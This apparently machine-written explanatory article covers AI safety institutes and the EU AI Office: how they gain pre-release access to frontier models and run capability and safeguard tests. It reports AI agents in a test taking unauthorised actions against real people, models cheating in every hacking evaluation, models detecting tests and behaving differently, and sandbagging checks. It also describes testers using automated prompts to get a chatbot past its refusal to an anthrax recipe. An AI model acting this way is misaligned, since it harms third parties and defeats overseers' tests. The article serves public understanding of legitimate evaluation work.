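# AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office in the oversight of frontier AI

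## What are the AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, and at least eight other countries have since formed similar ones. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as those behind chatbots) under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It can demand documents from a company, require it to change a model, and fine it.

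Three of these bodies matter most for the strongest models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. The US centre, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026, belongs to the country where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are headquartered. The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that enforces a law.

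### What the bodies test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify keep changing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*, the institute was testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. By autumn 2026, it was writing about the same companies' Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method of scoring the answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one that Scale AI developed with the US centre. It has 600 chemistry questions, such as how to synthesise a protein, whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best model was right about two thirds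 of the time. The models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as open to misuse.

Benchmarks are quick to run, but they can understate what a determined person could get out of a model. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, says that automated tests of hacking skills often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. The institute therefore also uses what it calls expert probing, in which specialists in cybersecurity and AI work directly with the model to see how much they can get it to do and how little human help it needs to finish a task.

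Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers evaluate them by trying to get past them. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reporter watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. The chatbot refused. The experts then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. A full assessment needs separate tests of safeguards and capability. If a model has dangerous knowledge that its safeguards keep from users, the danger to the public depends largely on how hard those safeguards are to break.

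In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. Its main advantage is that the developer can fix a weakness before the public has access to the model. UK AISI also tests models after release, which is useful because attack methods keep improving. In February 2026, the institute published a new automated technique for getting past the best-defended systems.

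### How the bodies arose

The British institute originated in a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of AI development had surprised even the company heads. The government already had a small team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had been at work since April 2023, according to the OECD. That team became the Frontier AI Taskforce and then, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Institute.

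Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent ministry at the time, kept the policy work of finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capabilities. The institute therefore began as a research body and was not responsible for promoting the technology.

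Ministers justified the UK's AI Safety Institute by the speed of events. The foreword to its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the government laid before Parliament, calls the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". In *About us*, the institute first described its mission as being to "minimise surprise" for the UK and humanity when AI advanced quickly and unexpectedly.

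The US AI Safety Institute dates from the same month. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* traces it to President Biden's executive order on AI. The administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access. By the end of that year they had published joint pre-deployment evaluations of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of o1.

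The European Commission created the EU AI Office in 2024, the year the EU adopted the AI Act, because it needed staff who could apply the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act puts duties on providers of these models, and further duties on providers of the most capable ones, which it classes as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules against providers since August 2026.

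Other governments mostly followed the British example. The OECD describes the UK body as the model for institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore, and The New York Times adds Australia, China and India. The Australian institute opened only in 2026, and that May UK AISI signed an agreement with it to share research findings and work on evaluation methods.

### New names and changed mandates

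Both original institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names, the British one first. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office. According to a government statement in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

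Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* treated the renaming as a real narrowing of the institute's work, while Kyle said that the work "won't change". The institute's record is closer to Kyle's account. The criminal misuse team was new, but most of the other work continued. The institute's first technical post, in May 2024, already covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, the behaviour of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the strength of safeguards. No post on its blog from before the renaming has a title about bias or free speech. The research agenda published three months after the renaming goes well beyond security in the narrow sense. Besides cyber misuse, crime and dangerous science, it covers AI systems that escape human control, the manipulation of people by AI, and the effects of wide AI use on the economy and society.

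According to its government web page, the AI Security Institute's current mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ..." and to develop and test ways of reducing them. Its old mission named the UK and humanity, rather than governments, as those it served. In July 2026 the prime minister reorganised the ministries, and the institute's old ministry no longer exists. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute among the functions moving to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

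The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, a date that the Department of Commerce's *ICYMI* (2025) confirms, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under Biden, the office had worked on defining the risks of AI and on guidance for reducing them, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) summarised it. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre six tasks instead:

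- develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry to write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system);
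- coordinate evaluations with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence community;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The centre kept the old institute's practice of testing by agreement with developers. The new list of tasks is notable for its attention to rivals and for its last item, which makes a testing body a party to disputes over other countries' rules. The centre is also to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples are not exhaustive, but they omit loss of human control over AI systems, which is a separate item on the British agenda. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw in the new name a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.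 That seems right as a description of the written mandate, though the centre kept the job of finding dangerous capabilities in American models.

The second American renaming came from a general order on terminology and had little to do with the centre itself. President Trump signed the executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026. The text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one. The "Super Intelligence" in the centre's name therefore does not mean machines that surpass human beings. The new name was in use by 12 October, in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

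The mandate hardly changed this time. The centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks in nearly the same words. The only differences are that "SI" replaces "AI" and general references to NIST staff replace the name of a particular NIST laboratory.

### Who can compel a developer?

UK AISI and CAISI test models with the developers' consent. If a developer refuses or withholds something, neither body has a legal remedy of its own. The New York Times noted that UK AISI has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. CAISI also has a part in the US administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, but its own list of tasks mentions only voluntary agreements.

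The EU AI Office is a regulator. A provider's duties under the AI Act are binding, and a provider can be fined just for failing to answer a formal demand. The Act also allows the Commission to evaluate a model, so a regulator may do the same work as a tester, but a developer is free to refuse only the tester.

| Body | Part of | Created | Main task | Can it compel developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
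| UK AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office (until 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; present name since February 2025 | Research into the risks of advanced AI; testing of models and safeguards | No |
| US centre (CAISSI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI since autumn 2026 | Voluntary standards; tests for national security risks; assessment of foreign models | No; it relies on voluntary agreements |
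| EU AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Supervision of general-purpose AI providers under the AI Act | Yes: information, changes to a model, fines |

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then uses it to set national standards. Testers of AI models do only the first half of that job. Sunak argued for the British institute on the grounds that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute now provides an outside check, but it has no power to impose consequences based on its findings.

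A tester can still have influence, and UK AISI's research agenda lists three ways it hopes to do so: keeping the government informed, turning findings into shared standards, and acting as a technical partner to developers. All three depend on others choosing to act, which they sometimes do. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. In April 2026 the institute published its results on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, and security experts cited the results widely. A company may also be more willing to show its weak points to a partner than to an inspector who can fine it.

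It has become harder to argue that this closeness is enough. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The US centre, CAISI, has a different difficulty because its mandate includes opposing foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. The AI Act applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, so CAISI may test a model for dangerous capabilities while arguing against the European rules that bind the model's developer.

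## How do the institutes get access to models before release?

Before its release, a frontier model runs only on computers its developer controls, so outside testers need the developer's permission to use it. UK AISI and the US centre get that permission largely through memoranda of understanding, which record what the two parties intend to do but are not enforceable in court. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has a legal right to demand access.

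### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after release. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and it and its British counterpart planned to suggest safety improvements to them. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

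Under the Trump administration, the centre renegotiated both agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the change to the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". Neither account identifies the clauses that changed, but the stated purpose shifted. NIST wrote mainly about safety research in 2024, and about national security and "the state of international AI competition" in 2026.

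NIST announced three further agreements on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that all five major American developers now gave the government early access. That count leaves out Meta, which has also built large models.

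The Microsoft agreement covers methods as well as models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes plans to build shared datasets and procedures with NIST for testing for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, so that different testers can repeat each other's work.

### The British agreements

Google DeepMind has let UK AISI test its most capable models since the institute opened in November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). By October 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers, as the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

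The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a broader agreement with Google DeepMind that December. Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is about using AI in public services and scientific research. In the part on security, Google DeepMind promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, but the memorandum doesn't define the phrase. The company also agrees to share information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum runs for 36 months.

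Isaac and Larter of Google DeepMind present the agreement as a move from testing into joint research. The subjects include how to monitor a model's chain of thought, which is the written reasoning it produces on the way to an answer, and how AI affects users' emotions and the economy.

UK AISI's partnership with Microsoft, announced alongside the American one in May 2026, also centres on research. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* lists methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and a study of how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. It does not mention access before release. Microsoft's announcement includes "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models", but gives no timing.

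### What an agreement provides

The full DeepMind memorandum is public, while NIST has described the American agreements in press releases. The memorandum and the press releases cover different points.

| Term | US agreements, as NIST describes them | UK memorandum with Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes | "Priority technical access"; no timing given |
| Versions with reduced or removed safeguards | Developers "frequently" provide them | Not mentioned |
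| Time allowed for testing | Not stated | Not stated |
| Work in classified settings | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Testing after release | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Confidentiality | Not stated | Compliance with data protection law; a separate agreement before any sharing of personal data |
| Who decides on publication | Not stated | Not stated |

Versions with fewer safeguards let testers measure a model's knowledge even where the released version would refuse to answer. UK AISI gets such versions, whether or not its memoranda provide for them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests, published on 1 December, of GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

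In classified settings, the US centre can use secret government knowledge, for instance about weapons. Staff from other agencies can take part in its evaluations, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes.

The gaps on time and publication are more serious. A tester with two days can try far less than one with a month, and a company could honour either country's agreement with a very short test. A separate American scheme under Executive Order 14409 does provide for an access window of up to 30 days, but its framework is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

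Isaac and Larter promise joint reports with UK AISI but do not say what would happen if the company disliked a finding. The British government also limits what outsiders can learn about access. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let UK AISI test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it lacked access or had access but did not report it.

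UK AISI's access also does not include information on how companies train their models. Some developers have pledged deeper and continuing access for evaluators from independent organisations who work inside the company.

### Why developers cooperate

Developers get free expertise they would struggle to hire. Microsoft says testing for national security risks depends on knowledge "uniquely held" by the two institutes and the agencies they work with. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly told FedScoop in 2024 that the agreement drew on the US institute's "wide expertise" to test models before wide deployment.

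Companies also have a political motive for giving the institutes access. The 2024 agreements came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed his company's agreement in a post quoted by SC Media, saying it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". A voluntary national scheme is less of a burden on a company than a different law in each state, although Altman did not make that comparison.

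Testing can become part of a larger commercial relationship, as in Google's British memorandum, which also raises the prospect of a "Gemini for Government" offer for public departments and a version of Gemini built around England's school curriculum. DSIT included a clause under which participation neither helps nor harms Google's bids for government contracts. The clause addresses the obvious conflict of interest, but a ministry that wants a company's investment and products still has reasons to avoid a dispute over access.

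Developers also help fund the institute's research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* records a £5.6 million pledge from OpenAI to the Alignment Project, a UK AISI programme that funds research on making AI systems act as intended.

The institute has published unwelcome findings despite these ties. In August 2026 its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6 Astra to test before releasing the model at the start of September.

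Early access gives governments more time to assess models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and that it had used this access to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Early access also helps the US centre fulfil its mandate to compare American systems with foreign ones.

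### When a developer withholds a model

The best documented refusal concerns Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. The Financial Times then reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had, and called this a first for a major model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claims only that it was the first such case involving Anthropic, which is safer given how little the British government discloses.

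Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that no organisation outside the United States had the model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes Anthropic as saying that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". That statement gives no reason for the restriction. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI could test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though it had also been limited to selected American organisations.

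A more likely explanation emerged in late September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that the US government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Mint inferred that Anthropic had followed this request when it held back Mythos 5.1. This inference fits the known facts, but Anthropic had not confirmed it.

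According to the official, the British test would have followed the American review. But if that review lasts until launch day, Britain has no time to test before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share unreleased models with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan said the next day that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December, though it is unclear from Help Net Security's account whether this was before release.

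The US government has also gone beyond requests. In June 2026 it imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users, and it lifted those on Fable 5 in July. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

Observers drew different lessons from the Mythos 5.1 case. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come" and argued that no serious British AI strategy can rely on UK AISI beyond the next two years. He thinks the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, considered the case a loss for safety in general because UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex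 blamed the voluntary system itself and called for mandatory independent testing.

The October reversal counts against McBride's forecast in the short run, but it supports his point about dependence. An informal American request was enough to put British access in doubt, and British ministers could only wait for the US government to change its position. Newton-Rex's remedy would only partly help. A British law could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, but it could not easily cover a model that an American company offers only to American customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

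Less is known about developers that have never announced an agreement. Meta appears in neither of NIST's announcements, and the British government has declined to say whether Meta gives UK AISI early access. It has also declined to say whether xAI does, which joined the American scheme only in May 2026. This uncertainty makes failures hard to explain. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers that UK AISI's analysis before release had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The institute may have missed the problem, seen it but been unable to stop the release, or never had access to the model.

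### Models that anyone can download

None of this applies to open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. An institute can then test the model without permission or a deadline. It can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so it does not need the developer to supply a version without them.

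AISI has tested two such models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found them four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The drawback is that testing can start only after release, when it is too late to keep the model out of the wrong hands. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Early access to closed models is therefore also useful because it gives the government time to strengthen its defences before open models catch up. If open models stay four to seven months behind, a dangerous hacking skill that UK AISI finds in an unreleased closed model is likely to be available for anyone to download within about half a year.

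## What happens in a government test, and what have the tests found?

When a government tests a frontier model, it first chooses a risk to measure, and it may publish a report at the end. The steps are easiest to follow at UK AISI, which has published detailed accounts of its hacking tests.

### Preparing a test

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists six areas of testing: hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to work autonomously, loss of human control, safeguards, and effects on society. The area determines the kind of test. A set of questions can measure what a model knows about biology, but finding out whether chatbots make people emotionally dependent takes a trial with human participants.

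The developer then gives the institute access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The testers send requests to the model on the developer's computers and receive its answers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes hacking tests in which models can access the open internet and have some safety filters turned off. In July 2026, AI agents in one such test acted against real people and organisations. Testers write instructions that set the limits of the exercise. According to OpenAI, the instructions for the July test identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits.

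The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers build a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, use tools and break a long job into parts. The quality of the scaffold affects the score. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) to reach a 25% success rate.

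A test score reflects both the model and its scaffold. The institute warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because it does not always build a special scaffold for each model and often cannot retrain a model on specialised data, which some attackers could do with an open-weight model.

### Automated tasks

UK AISI runs its automated tests in Inspect, a program it wrote and made freely available in April 2024. Inspect gives a model its instructions and tools, manages long exchanges, and can use a second model to mark the answers. The institute has since added software for running AI agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other computers. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world used these tools. Shared software makes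 it easier for one group to repeat another's test.

Many of the hacking tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Marking is simple because the model either finds the text or does not. The institute sorts the tasks into four levels of difficulty, from tasks suited to a technically minded beginner to tasks that require an expert with at least ten years' experience. It usually runs each task several times because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

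No model could complete any expert-level cyber tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

### "The Last Ones"

Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to combine many steps across several computers. UK AISI measures this longer work on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In a note included in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, the institute thanks the American security company for designing and building the ranges used in its research.

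One range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the exercise does not measure whether the attacker could break in. The network is also small and undefended, and its designers deliberately left a route through it.

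In the tests that AISI published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

The institute later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed to finish that range. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that Anthropic had also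 given the newer version to its partners. The first published result therefore understated the abilities of a model that organisations outside Anthropic were using.

### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed. A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, the ends of the interval are:

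(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and from about 31% to 83% for six in ten, so the two overlap widely. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The results on "The Last Ones" therefore do not prove that the newer version was better, although its success on "Cooling Tower" makes this more likely. They also do not show whether the newer version was better than GPT-5.5.

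Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating the model's abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 had matched it on several hacking benchmarks. UK AISI's results support the claim that the two models were close, but they also suggest that the abilities were notable, since no model had finished the range before April. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's view was that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

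Even if a model's true success rate were 11%, the bottom of the interval, an attacker using it would have about a 69% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. In a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so it cannot measure this effect.

### From transcripts to publication

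After the runs, the testers examine the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. A long run can produce far more text than a person could read, so the institute uses software to find passages worth reading. AISI released one such tool, Transect, in October 2026 to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Examining a run can change how a score should be interpreted. The first version of Mythos Preview failed "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the part of the range that simulated ordinary office computing, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. Transcripts can also reveal cheating, which the institute has found in all its hacking evaluations.

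Testers also read transcripts to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. The monitor found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. This is limited reassurance, because a model could underperform deliberately without writing down its reasoning.

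The institute reports weaknesses to the developer and may then publish its results. It leaves out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The Trends Report doesn't name the models it covers, but the institute's separate articles on hacking do.

Ministers see some findings before the public does. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the prime minister saw the latest hacking results before the institute published them on 1 December 2026. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public did not see the results until about two weeks after the model came out.

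### A harder range

Those results came from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. Unlike "The Last Ones", the network has strong security controls and no deliberately built route through it.

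The institute spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of tokens, while its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

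| Model | Range | Complete solutions | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | "The Last Ones" | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | "Cooling Tower" | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | "The Last Ones" | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
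| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The two Astra models applied known techniques, but according to Help Net Security they also formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

The result has several limits. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that the testers had meant to protect, so the models started in a better position than intended, though without login details. No human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and the testers had turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons. The next version of the range will test models starting from outside the network as well as inside it.

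Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human helper could improve performance.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He advised organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably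 out of date.

### How quickly hacking ability is growing

There are too few ranges to show a long-term trend, so UK AISI measures progress with its larger collection of short tasks. It first estimated how long each task would take a human expert, by timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds a given share of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, meaning that it would complete four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

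The institute fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time to estimate how many months the horizon takes to double. In November 2025 it put this doubling time at eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

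Part of this apparent acceleration may come from the choice of dates. The hacking trend in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, while the estimate of 4.7 months leaves out the earlier models. But the estimate does not depend on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. The independent evaluator METR measures time horizons for software work, and its data imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

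Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. The institute said in May that it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks had also become too easy. Only six would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Tasks cannot be used to measure the limits of a model that completes nearly all of them, so 4.7 months is best read as a measurement of progress up to early 2026.

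### Chemistry, biology and loss of control

The Trends Report covers more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. Its results are a year old, but it is still the institute's broadest public survey.

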